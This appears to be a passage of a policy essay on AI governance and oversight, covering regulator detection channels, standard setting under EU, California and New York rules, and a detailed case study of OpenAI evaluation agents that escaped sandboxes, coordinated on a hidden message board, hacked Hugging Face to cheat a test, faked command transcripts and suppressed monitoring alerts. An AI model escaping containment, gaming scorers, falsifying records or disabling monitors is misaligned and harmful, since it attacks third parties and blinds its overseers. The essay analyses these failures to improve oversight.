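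These objections rule out using the bound to measure a real regime. They don't affect the simpler idea behind it, that when one stage loses a distinction, the next can't use it unless it arrives by another route. One can therefore follow two kinds of conduct that need different treatment through a regime and find where officials start treating them alike. In British workplaces, officials couldn't tell a building full of radon from a safe one, because hardly anyone had tested either. In the water regime of the 1980s, research had distinguished clean supplies from contaminated ones, and the contaminated ones exceeded the European limit, but the ministers' waiver let many of their suppliers carry on as suppliers of clean water did. The weak component was the detector in the radon case and the effector in the water case. This method doesn't show how much a weak component limits the regime, or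 whether improving it would be worth the money.

### Complexity and closed loops in AI governance

Some recent writers on AI start from a problem Ashby's table leaves out, which is that a system can change while somebody is trying to control it. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, treat AI models, their developers and the surrounding infrastructure as a *complex system*, one whose many parts interact so that small changes can have large and unpredictable effects. They expect new abilities to appear suddenly and failures to spread between connected systems.

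They recommend acting early and on a large scale, revising rules as information arrives, and intervening on weaker evidence. For example, a regulator might tighten a safety standard when interim tests suggest a dangerous capability, without waiting for the final results. They also think human oversight may be too limited for systems used by very large numbers of people, so automated oversight, which amplifies the regulator in Ashby's terms, may become necessary despite its faults.

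Kolt and his colleagues argue that the harm from waiting often multiplies, while the cost of precautions often only adds up. If a harm doubles every week, a month's delay makes it about sixteen times larger, so even a fairly expensive precaution may be worthwhile. But if the harm doesn't spread, most of the advantage of acting early disappears. They accept that this depends on how closely an AI system is connected to others. Their evidence is mainly analogies with pandemics, finance and the climate, which make the mechanism plausible but can't show how often AI failures spread in this way.

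Kolt and colleagues also compared four official frameworks, from the United States, China and the European Union. All four had procedures for revision, but those procedures did not specify what information should trigger one. Kolt and colleagues don't consider this necessarily a defect, because detailed rules can't anticipate every situation and an open-ended standard leaves room for judgement. That is reasonable, although such a standard also permits inaction.

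*From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (Paz, 2025) focuses on how companies adapt to regulation. If the law places heavier duties on high-risk systems, a company may divide a product into parts that each fall below the threshold. Compliance then rises while the harm moves elsewhere. Paz recommends mapping the interactions between companies, users and regulators, and simulating a policy before adopting it.

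The argument relies on general properties of complex systems, and Paz takes it too far in claiming that better risk assessment can't solve the basic problem. British water companies were adaptive organisations with budgets to protect, and they still met the pesticide limit once households were paying. Simulation has a weakness that Dunsire's collibration shared, because someone has to specify how companies will react. It can still help show which assumptions a policy depends on.

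Closed-loop models have a narrower scope. In *CENTRY*, Banerjee and Raju (2026) propose software that supervises a single AI system after its release. The software predicts how the system will interact with its surroundings, measures the prediction error, infers its possible causes and updates its estimates. It divides risk by source (datasets, hardware and models) and changes how the system uses each to keep the risk within a budget.

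Banerjee and Raju prove that the method stays within its risk budget under stated assumptions, and illustrate it with an example. The controller can't observe expected harm directly, so it has to infer the risk from behaviour. They acknowledge that behaviour alone may not reveal which of the three sources is responsible. If bad data and a faulty model produced identical behaviour, the controller would have no basis for choosing between two remedies, just as the river sensors could not tell an accident from deliberate dumping. Their controller can also reconfigure the thing it controls, which no public regulator can do to a company.

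Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, applies requisite variety to AI agents, systems that choose and carry out a series of actions. He argues that a single audit, if it is the only oversight, is the wrong kind of instrument for a fleet of agents that keeps producing new behaviour. He describes this as an application of Ashby's law and "not an information-theoretic proof". He also argues that a legal condition can work as part of a control loop only if somebody can measure it, a channel carries the measurement, a rule turns the measurement into a decision, and the decision leads to an intervention.

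Janssen's best example involves two agents in one company. One is allowed to read confidential documents about a deal, and the other is allowed to send messages to the trading desk. An ordinary log records that the first agent read a document and the second sent a message, but not whether the message contained anything from the document. An illegal leak and an innocent message therefore leave identical entries, and adding verdicts or penalties cannot distinguish them. Janssen concludes that the record must show the legal category of the information and where it came from.

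Janssen has designed an experiment to test this, but his July 2026 report gives no results. Three panels of experts would judge the same cases, one from bare logs, one from logs that also trace where information came from, and one from records that add the legal categories. If the panel with bare logs does as well as the one with full records on questions like the confidential deal, he accepts that his criterion is either false or trivial in that setting.

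## Detectors: how regulators learn what frontier AI developers do

Governments learn about frontier AI mostly from the companies that build it. A new model runs on the developer's own computers, and hardly anyone outside the company can use it before its release, so a regulator can't walk in and spot a problem the way a factory inspector can spot an unguarded machine. The detectors in these regimes are therefore mainly duties to publish or report, which Hood would call requisitions. Government institutes also test some models, if the developer agrees.

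A regulator wants to know what a model can do, how the developer is handling it, and whether anything has gone wrong. A good source of information on one of these can be useless for the others.

### Reports, audits and tests

| Channel | Who informs whom | How soon | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety frameworks and model reports | Developer informs the public | Model reports come at release | Models that stay inside the company |
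| Summaries of risk from internal use | Large developer informs California's emergency office | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | Whatever the developer didn't assess |
| Incident reports | Developer informs the state | 15 days in California; 72 hours in New York from 2027 | Most incidents in which nobody is hurt |
| Whistleblowing | Employee informs officials | Whenever the employee decides to | Problems that staff overlook or think minor |
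| Information requests and subpoenas | Developer answers a public authority | By a deadline in the request | Anything the authority doesn't know to ask about |
| Audits in Illinois | Outside auditor checks the developer | Once a year | Events that start and finish between audits |
| Government testing | Institute staff examine the model | Usually before release | How the developer runs the model internally |

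The most visible of these documents is the *system card*, in which a developer describes a new model's tests and safeguards. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and then a similar document, called a transparency report, for each model they release. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection notes that the law sets no particular standard for these disclosures. A developer only has to explain whether and how it deals with catastrophic risks. Outsiders can therefore check whether a company keeps its own promises, but they can't easily compare it with a competitor.

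Checking whether developers keep their promises still has some value. In February 2026, a watchdog group claimed that OpenAI had violated SB 53 when it released its GPT-5.3-Codex model. The dispute involved the wording of OpenAI's own safety report. OpenAI said it believed it was complying. Fortune (2026) asked the attorney general's office, which would not confirm or deny an investigation.

Developers publish a transparency report when they release a model, but they may use the model internally for months beforehand, or never release it. SB 53 has few requirements for this internal use. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use, according to the office's page *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. The law's text, reproduced by Counsel Stack, exempts these summaries from California's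 public records act, along with incident reports and reports from employees. There are good reasons for the exemption, such as protecting trade secrets and avoiding publicizing security holes, but it also keeps the watchdog groups that study system cards from seeing the summaries, which may cover the most important models.

Incident reports have a stricter timetable and a narrower scope. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) points out that California, New York and Illinois all use the same definition of a "critical safety incident", which covers four kinds of event. Three require actual harm, ranging from a bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The fourth is a model using deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This counts only if the deception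 happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Under a similar rule, a chemical plant would not have to report a burst tank that hurt nobody. When developers must report an incident, the law requires little more than the date and a short summary.

Employees can fill some of these gaps. SB 53 protects staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents if they report a serious danger to state or federal authorities, and it requires large developers to set up an anonymous internal reporting channel. Other employees who find a problem have to rely on general employment law, as do employees in New York, where the RAISE Act adds little protection for whistleblowers. Whistleblowing is the only channel in the table that can reveal what a company has decided to keep quiet. But it depends on someone understanding what they have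 seen and being willing to risk a very well-paid job.

Public authorities can also demand information. The European Commission sent its first compulsory requests to providers of general-purpose models in August 2026, the month it gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for those models. It can fine a company for a wrong or misleading answer, and if the documents aren't enough it can evaluate the model itself. This is stronger than waiting for a report, because the Commission chooses the questions. But the company still fills in the requisition itself, and the Commission has no third-party records against which to check the answers.

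According to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026), Illinois's SB 315 is the first law to require third-party safety auditors. Auditors can ask to see records that no published report mentions, which is an advance on relying on companies to describe themselves. However, the audits are a year apart, and a lot can change at an AI company in that time.

The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test models directly, under voluntary agreements. Their tests can reveal a lot about what models are able to do. When OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its agents had broken into another company, it cited the UK institute's finding that models such as GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's newest at the time, could increasingly sustain long and complicated cyber operations. The institute had correctly measured the relevant ability, but it could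 not have learned from such a test that OpenAI's research network was not secure.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could attack software. It ran them as agents in *sandboxes*, isolated computing environments without internet access, and reduced the safeguards that make its public models refuse such work. Without being told to, the agents got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to look for answers to the test. The episode is a useful case for studying detection because so many different people could have noticed it.

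Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion, which began around 11 July. The company found it within days, using AI tools that separate real warnings from noise in its security data. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described an attack that an autonomous system ran from start to finish. By then the company had reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events and informed law enforcement, but it did not know whose model was responsible.

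OpenAI also did not know at first that it was the attacker. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reconstructs the events from a talk OpenAI gave in August. On 16 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI. On 19 July, OpenAI's own monitoring flagged strange activity inside its network, and it began to investigate. The next day it asked Hugging Face to cancel stolen credentials it had found in the investigation. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them because the attacker had used them, which is how OpenAI learned that it was the attacker. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

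The accounts of this discovery don't quite match. OpenAI wrote in its July announcement that its security team had discovered the activity internally. California later sued the company, and the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* states that OpenAI claims it became aware of its loss of control only after Hugging Face informed it of the attack. Both accounts can be partly true, because OpenAI found the agents in its own network but connected them to the break-in only after talking with the victim.

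How much OpenAI's staff had already seen is more troubling. The table draws on OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), which covers the longer technical report OpenAI published the same day.

| Date in 2026 | What reached OpenAI's staff | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The significance did not reach the leaders who handled the July incident |
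| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to the message board | On-call staff decided that the evaluation need not stop |
| 4–5 July | Heavy agent activity knocked out an internal service | The security team closed one route and later rebuilt the service, which also wiped the board; testing resumed |
| 19 July | An alert flagged unusual use of credentials | OpenAI started stopping the test runs and investigated widely |

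The first message on the board dates from 12 May, so the agents had been communicating without permission for nearly ten weeks before OpenAI understood what had happened. For most of that time, the company's detectors worked in the narrow sense that a signal reached a person. But different people received the signals, and each treated the part they saw as a local fault. The same problem arises when the police and the tax office each hold half the evidence against a smuggler.

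OpenAI also had evidence that nobody had looked at in the right way. After the incident, it reanalysed the written reasoning that its models produce as they work and found that, over one training run, agents had increasingly probed their surroundings for hidden files and ways around the limits on their tools. Training had sometimes rewarded them for this. OpenAI found the pattern partly because it had tuned its monitors with hindsight, which made the behaviour much easier to find than it would have been to notice the first time.

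OpenAI also brought in three people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, and Redwood Research, which studies how to control them. They worked on OpenAI's premises for a total of six days. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes how agents coordinated the attack over several days through the message board. According to a summary with the same title (Greenblatt, 2026), about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used the board, and some 700 joined the attack. Within four hours they had a general method of cheating on the test. They then spent days trying to make the cheating look legitimate, because they had wrongly concluded that the automatic scorer would reject it. GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for only about 5 per cent of the activity. Most of the rest came from a research model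 that no system card would have covered, because OpenAI never meant to release it.

More than 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts contained false records of what a command had returned, because agents had worked out how to fake them. The fakes the investigators found were obvious trial runs, and agents that tried to rewrite the original logs failed. The investigators also found that agents only rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people, as opposed to the scorer. Still, anyone who relies on logs to audit an AI developer has to ask who or what wrote them.

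This investigation was only partly independent. METR took no payment, but OpenAI set the period to examine as 7 to 13 July, which left out the signs in May and June and the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems. The agreement also excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and response. Greenblatt writes that the team did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI's document is 37 pages long and the outsiders' is 91. The longer report has much more information about the agents, but OpenAI is readers' only source on what the company knew.

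### What the state learned, and when

None of the public detectors found the hack. At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services said that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, added that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

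Arnold and Llerena, writing before the August reports, reached a less definite answer. Nobody was hurt, so only the deception clause could apply. They thought it arguable that the agents had deceived OpenAI, and also that the test was not designed to provoke this behaviour, since it was meant to provoke hacking inside a sandbox. The hardest condition to meet was that the incident demonstrate a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The faked transcripts have since strengthened the case for deception somewhat, but they add little evidence of that greater risk.

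Arnold and Llerena think the deeper problem is that officials often can't tell whether an event meets the definition until they have the information a report would have given them. They want the reporting duty to cover events that would change what people believe about the risks, such as a serious security failure or a surprising ability in biology or hacking, even when nobody has been hurt. A developer could send a short notice at once and a full account after it had dealt with the emergency. They also warn against attaching reporting duties to risk assessments that have no required minimum, because a company can then reduce what it must report by assessing less. SB 53's requirement to summarize "any assessment" of internal use seems to have this weakness.

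A spokesperson for the emergency office told Mission Local that SB 53 is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. That is reasonable, but the number of incidents known so far doesn't suggest that wider reporting would overwhelm officials with trivial reports. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes the attorney general, Rob Bonta, as calling the attack "only one of 80 known incidents". Even if that count is right, one person could read 80 short notices in a week. OpenAI itself now wants a tougher law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

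After the incident became public, states used their legal powers to demand information from OpenAI. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed the company in late August. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced that state's subpoena at the end of September, about ten weeks after OpenAI's disclosure. California sued in November. Johnson's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) reports that the state accuses the company of stonewalling its investigation. In the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), an OpenAI spokesperson responds that the company has made an extensive and transparent effort to understand the problem, which he says every major AI laboratory has identified. No court has yet ruled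 on the dispute. However, a state can only subpoena information about an event it already knows about, and California knew about this one because Hugging Face had caught the intruder and OpenAI had disclosed its involvement.

Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had also broken into outside systems, after OpenAI's announcement had drawn attention to the subject. Reuters journalists tied OpenAI to a May incident that the company had not previously disclosed, in which agents hijacked a German website. The working detectors in the summer of 2026 were therefore a victim's security team, the press, and developers' willingness to disclose incidents. In Hood's terms, the state was relying on nodal receivers.

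### What a test can measure

Even with full access to every model, regulators would have to measure what each one can do, and the tools for doing so are poor.

METR's best-known measure is the *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. In June 2026 METR published three incompatible time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol and cautioned that they were not robust. Long tasks are scarce and expensive to build, which makes any estimate for a strong model uncertain. Cheating by models adds to the uncertainty. Arnold and Llerena quote METR's finding that AI models "routinely attempted to cheat on our hardest evaluation tasks".

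Suppose, for example, that a model attempts ten tasks that would each take a skilled person eight hours. It solves four honestly, fails three and cheats on three. If the evaluator counts cheating as failure, the success rate is 40 per cent, so the horizon is below eight hours. Excluding the three cheating attempts raises the rate to four out of seven, or 57 per cent, and counting them as successes raises it to 70 per cent, so either method puts the horizon above eight hours. Each method is defensible, depending on whether you care about what the model will do for an honest user or what it could do if it ignored the rules. A law that set a threshold at eight hours would have to specify which method to use.

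Models can also recognise a test. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, showed models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets and asked which came from tests and which from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model scored 0.83 and humans 0.92. Newer models are probably better at it. Test results are usually trusted because the subject can't tell when anyone is watching. That reason doesn't hold for a model that can recognise a test, though recognising a test doesn't prove that the model behaves differently in one.

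In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI found agents reasoning at length about how the test's scorer worked, which it calls *metagaming*. The agents had read about a version of the scorer that checks whether a solution is genuine. OpenAI's version didn't check, so they gained nothing from days of effort to fool it. The scorer was meant only to record the agents' behaviour, but their mistaken belief about how it worked changed what they did.

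The monitoring tools are also vulnerable. According to Axios, the agents could read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI, including sensor credentials for its cybersecurity monitoring tool. The Associated Press reports that in early October OpenAI also disclosed that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring.

### Gaming in English hospitals

People were gaming measurements long before AI. Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood (2006), in *What's measured is what matters*, studied the targets that the British government set for the health service in England in the early 2000s. Each year the government rated every hospital and ambulance trust from zero to three stars, largely on whether it had met a few key targets, and published the results. Managers of trusts with no stars could lose their jobs. Bevan and Hood compared the reported improvements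 with what auditors, inspectors and surveys had found about how the trusts achieved them.

The reported share of patients who spent more than four hours in accident and emergency departments fell from 23 per cent in 2002 to 5.3 per cent by the spring of 2004. But some hospitals kept patients waiting in ambulances outside until staff were confident of treating them within four hours, because the time was counted only from when patients entered the department.

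Ambulance services had to reach 75 per cent of life-threatening calls within eight minutes, and inspectors found that a third of the services had "corrected" some of their response times. A chart of honestly recorded times slopes down smoothly past eight minutes, but the charts for some of the services that had changed their times showed a spike at eight minutes and then a drop.

At Bristol Eye Hospital, managers met a target for new patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which no target covered. At least 25 patients lost some of their sight.

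Bevan and Hood argued that nobody could say how much of the improvement was real, because the government hadn't set up a systematic audit of the data. The regime depended on a few measures standing for everything that mattered, and on managers not exploiting the difference between the two. They recommended better auditing, some unpredictability about what would be assessed, and more scrutiny through in-person visits. Their evidence comes from scattered inspections, so it doesn't establish how common gaming was overall, but it does show that the published figures couldn't be accepted without checking.

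A frontier developer has similar reasons to look good on a published test, and the Bristol case is the most worrying precedent. If regulators concentrate on released models, a company under pressure can take care with those and neglect the ones it uses internally, without lying. AI agents add a further difficulty. An inspector could question a manager who altered an ambulance log, because the manager knew about it, but when an AI agent fakes a transcript, the developer may know no more about it than the regulator does.

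### Staff, money and computers

Regulators also need staff to read what developers send in. The EU AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, but they promoted AI research and innovation as well as enforcing the law. The UK AI Security Institute is probably the best-equipped public body. In 2025 it said it had more than 100 technical staff, £66 million a year, and priority access to computing worth over £1.5 billion. CAISI's predecessor received $10 million from Congress in 2024.

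Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing alone in 2024, roughly eighty times the British institute's annual budget. In 2025 the institute offered technical staff between £65,000 and £145,000, while OpenAI's share awards averaged about $1.5 million per employee, according to the Wall Street Journal. These figures are one or two years old, and the developers have grown much larger since.

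How much a regulator's smaller resources matter depends on the job. Checking a company's work takes far fewer people and computers than doing it, and a tax inspector doesn't need to earn as much as the people whose returns she reads. As a rough guide to scale, in 2014 the US Federal Reserve had a team of 15 to 20 people for each of the eight largest bank holding companies. Teams of that size for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI would need 75 to 100 people in total, which a rich country could afford. Recruiting them is harder, because developers offer very high pay to the same people who could recognise the significance of an agent's note on a message board.

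### Supervision and its risks

In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Wills proposes supervising AI developers the way regulators supervise banks, without relying mainly on reports. He defines supervision by two powers. Supervisors can obtain private information at any time, outside a formal investigation, by reading internal documents, sitting in on meetings and interviewing employees at every level. They can also decide how to act on it, from raising a concern privately to delaying a release.

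In Wills's scheme, the law would require companies to submit to supervision before doing certain things, such as training a model above some threshold of computing power. Companies would report regularly to supervisors, who could then follow up on anything that worried them. At first, supervisors might do little more than pass on good safety practices from one developer to another. If they found something serious, they could delay a release, require changes or, in an extreme case, revoke a licence.

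His argument for all this is that when a technology changes quickly, a legislature doesn't know what rules to write, and any rules it does write may be out of date by the time they apply. Supervisors can learn the business first and act later. They would also see what a company does with models it hasn't released, which is where the summer's incidents happened. A supervisor with access to OpenAI in June could have asked why the evaluation was still running after the alert, though it's less certain that they would have, since OpenAI's own staff had the same information and thought the matter was under control.

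Supervisors can misuse their discretion. They may treat firms arbitrarily, leave them unsure what the rules are, or block useful products. Their remit may expand until they neglect the worst dangers. An office that holds every frontier developer's secrets would also be an attractive target for spies. Given these risks, Wills argues in *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, the article that his essay summarises, that governments should use supervision only where no other kind of regulation can do the job and the goal matters more than the risks of discretion. He thinks frontier AI meets both conditions.

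People in the field worry most about regulatory capture, and supervision makes it more likely. A supervisor who spends years with one company gets to know its people, absorbs their view of what is normal, and may hope to work there one day. Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how companies gain this sort of influence in the United States. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, 13 advocacy, nine information management, and seven the industry's social status. Information management bears most directly on detection. These counts reflect what experts worry about, so they don't measure how often capture occurs.

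Banking regulators have developed some defences, such as moving supervisors to a different firm every few years, making them wait before they can take a job in the industry, and examining one question across all firms at once. Each reduces the familiarity that makes a supervisor useful. Dunsire's collibration might help, because a rival developer or an insurer has no reason to play down a developer's failings.

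In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI promised to do the same. This is the closest thing to supervision that any frontier developer has accepted. It could remove the worst constraint on the August investigation, in which three people arrived after the event and had six days, because evaluators who already knew the systems could start on the day of the alert. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports METR's view that a full investigation of an incident could take weeks or months and would need deep access.

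But evaluators whom a company invites are in a weaker position than supervisors. The company can narrow the scope of their work, as OpenAI did in August, or let the arrangement lapse when it becomes embarrassing. An evaluator who wants to be invited back has a reason to be tactful even if, like METR, it takes no money. The law allowed the Swedish safety delegates to stop the machine. Without a similar power, an embedded evaluator who disagreed with the on-call staff on 27 June could only have said so.

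### Is detection the weakest part?

OpenAI lost control of its agents, they attacked another company, and no public detector picked it up. The reporting laws probably didn't apply. Published reports don't cover models that companies keep internal, government institutes test what a model can do but not how its developer manages it, and the subpoenas came after newspapers had reported the incident. Bonta's lawyers allege that the extent of the problem is still unknown. If they are right, nobody can tell whether the standards are too weak or the penalties too low, just as nobody could for pesticides in English drinking water before someone measured them.

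One objection is that OpenAI already knew. Its staff saw the message board in May and traced an alert to it in June, but the tests continued. They had the best view of the system of anyone, so it isn't obvious that sending the same evidence to an office in Sacramento would have changed anything. An official who received the June alert would have had to decide, like the engineer on call, whether this was bad enough to stop a valuable experiment, and no law or published threshold answered that question. On this view, the missing part is a standard for when to stop, or someone with the authority to insist on stopping.

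The reply is good, but it assumes a regulator would have been no better than OpenAI at connecting the signals. At OpenAI, the signals went to different teams, which had experiments to finish. An outsider with standing access, no stake in the results and the May observation already on file might well have interpreted the June alert differently.

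## Standard setting: what frontier AI developers are held to

A usable standard names a measurable variable, sets a threshold and requires a response when the threshold is crossed. The EPA's arsenic standard for drinking water does all three. It sets a limit of 10 micrograms per litre, which a laboratory can check, and requires suppliers to act when they exceed it. If the rule required only that water be "safe", a supplier and an inspector could argue for years about a reading of 13. Without a duty to act, the supplier could report 13 every quarter and stay within the law. The EPA has made most of the decision for the supplier in advance, whereas the OpenAI staff who traced an alert to the agents' message board on 27 June had to work out for themselves whether it was bad enough to stop the test.

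All three are harder to supply for frontier AI. A regulator can't wait until a model has helped somebody build a biological weapon and then count the deaths, so the variable has to be something that comes earlier, usually a *capability*, meaning what the model can do in a test. But nobody knows how well a model must do on such a test before releasing it becomes dangerous. People also disagree about the right response, which might range from an extra filter on the model's answers to abandoning the model.

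### The European rules

The EU AI Act puts its strictest duties on models with *systemic risk*, which roughly means the risks that come with capabilities at or beyond the level of the most advanced models. It presumes a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of California's figure. The provider must evaluate the model, assess and mitigate its systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Act doesn't specify how much risk may remain after mitigation.

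The safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) contains the details. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models. Nine independent experts led the drafting, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the former member of the European Parliament Marietje Schaake. Markus Anderljung, first author of the 2023 paper that proposed three building blocks for regulating frontier AI, was a vice-chair. Drafting took nine months and included several rounds of comments from companies, civil society and other experts.

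The chapter is closer in form to the arsenic limit than any other current text. According to the edition on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* website, a company that signs must divide each major risk into measurable tiers defined by what the model can do, including at least one tier higher than the model has yet reached. The company then decides whether the risk is acceptable, leaving a safety margin for mistakes such as a test that failed to reveal everything the model could do. If the risk is not acceptable, the company may not continue developing, selling or using the model until it has reduced and reassessed the risk.

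The Code prescribes a kind of variable and a response, but the company chooses the threshold. The company has to justify its choice, and the AI Office receives the unredacted framework. Before release, the company must send the office a report explaining why the remaining risk is acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that explanation would no longer hold. European officials can therefore at least see the reasoning and object to it.

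Signing the Code is voluntary. The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that signed all three chapters, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. xAI signed only the safety chapter (Reuters, *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*, 2025). Meta refused to sign, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said that the Code created legal uncertainties and went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Euronews, 2025). DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list either. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act, but has to find another way to show that it does. Even for signatories, the Code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

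### California and New York

California's SB 53 leaves much more for the company to decide. The law, as reproduced in AGORA's database entry *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including the thresholds it uses to identify dangerous capabilities, its precautions, its security for unreleased models, its use of outside assessors and the risks from its internal use of models.

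The law doesn't set any of the thresholds, and nobody in the state government has to approve them. The law does define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. That definition determines which risks the company has to write about, but it doesn't set a maximum probability for them.

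The law forbids a company to break its own framework, and the state can seek a penalty if it does. The company can also change the framework. It must then publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but nobody has to accept the justification.

The developer also decides when some of its duties begin. It must publish a transparency report for a new model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one, and one of the ten subjects in the framework is how the developer determines whether a modification is substantial.

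New York nearly had a stricter standard. The RAISE Act that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 prohibited large developers from releasing a model that would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". "Unreasonable" is vague, but the legislature had chosen that threshold and a court could have interpreted it. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The legislature could have responded by defining an unreasonable risk. Instead, as Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains, the amendments of March 2026 removed the prohibition and copied most of California's framework duty.

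The New York State Senate's text of the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* still differs from California's law in requiring the framework to describe "in detail" how the company handles each subject, a phrase that California's law lacks. It also bars a large developer from building or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The statement covers only matters such as the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, so this requirement falls short of a licence. More importantly, Cooley notes that the Department of Financial Services can write rules under the Act, including further reporting requirements, while the agency that administers California's law has no similar power. The department could therefore make companies disclose their thresholds in a common format, but it's less clear that it could choose the thresholds itself.

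| Source of the standard | Variable | Threshold | Required response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arsenic limit | Micrograms per litre | 10, set by the EPA | Tell customers and reduce the level |
| EU AI Act | Systemic risk | None stated | Assess and mitigate |
| EU Code of Practice | Capabilities, in measurable tiers | Set and justified by the developer | Stop until the risk is acceptable |
| SB 53 | Whatever the developer's framework names | Set by the developer | Whatever the framework promises |
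| RAISE Act, as signed in 2025 | Risk of critical harm | "Unreasonable" | Do not release the model |
| RAISE Act, as amended in 2026 | As in SB 53 | As in SB 53 | As in SB 53 |

### When the company sets the dial

California law, and New York law from 2027, requires frontier AI developers to follow the safety standards they set for themselves. The state can check whether a developer meets its own standards, but it can't reject those standards as too weak.

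Suppose Company A promises not to release any model that completes more than 20 per cent of a set of hacking tasks, and Company B sets its limit at 60 per cent. If both release a model that completes 40 per cent, the public faces the same danger from each. But only Company A has broken the law, because it exceeded its own limit. Its lawyers will probably recommend a higher or vaguer limit next year.

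Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy shows how a company can change a standard it set for itself. The first version, published in September 2023, committed Anthropic to pausing the training of more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind what the models could do. Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026), the company dropped that pledge and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new version relies instead on published safety roadmaps and risk reports.

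There is a reasonable argument for the change. If Anthropic pauses and a less careful rival doesn't, the dangerous model still arrives, and Anthropic has lost its influence over how. But the change makes the policy a different kind of standard. The old pledge depended on Anthropic's own models and safeguards, which it could control. The new one also depends on its lead over rivals, so the same model with the same safeguards could require a pause one month and not the next because another company had released something.

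The pledge may never have been enforceable in California. Anthropic described the Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary, and had published a separate framework for complying with SB 53 in December 2025. Even if the pledge had been in that framework, Anthropic could have changed it by publishing the new text and its reasons within 30 days. A company can therefore keep its more ambitious promises out of the document that is legally enforceable.

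OpenAI's Preparedness Framework had more effect in a comparable test. The April 2025 version defines two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI said in that version that it would halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards.

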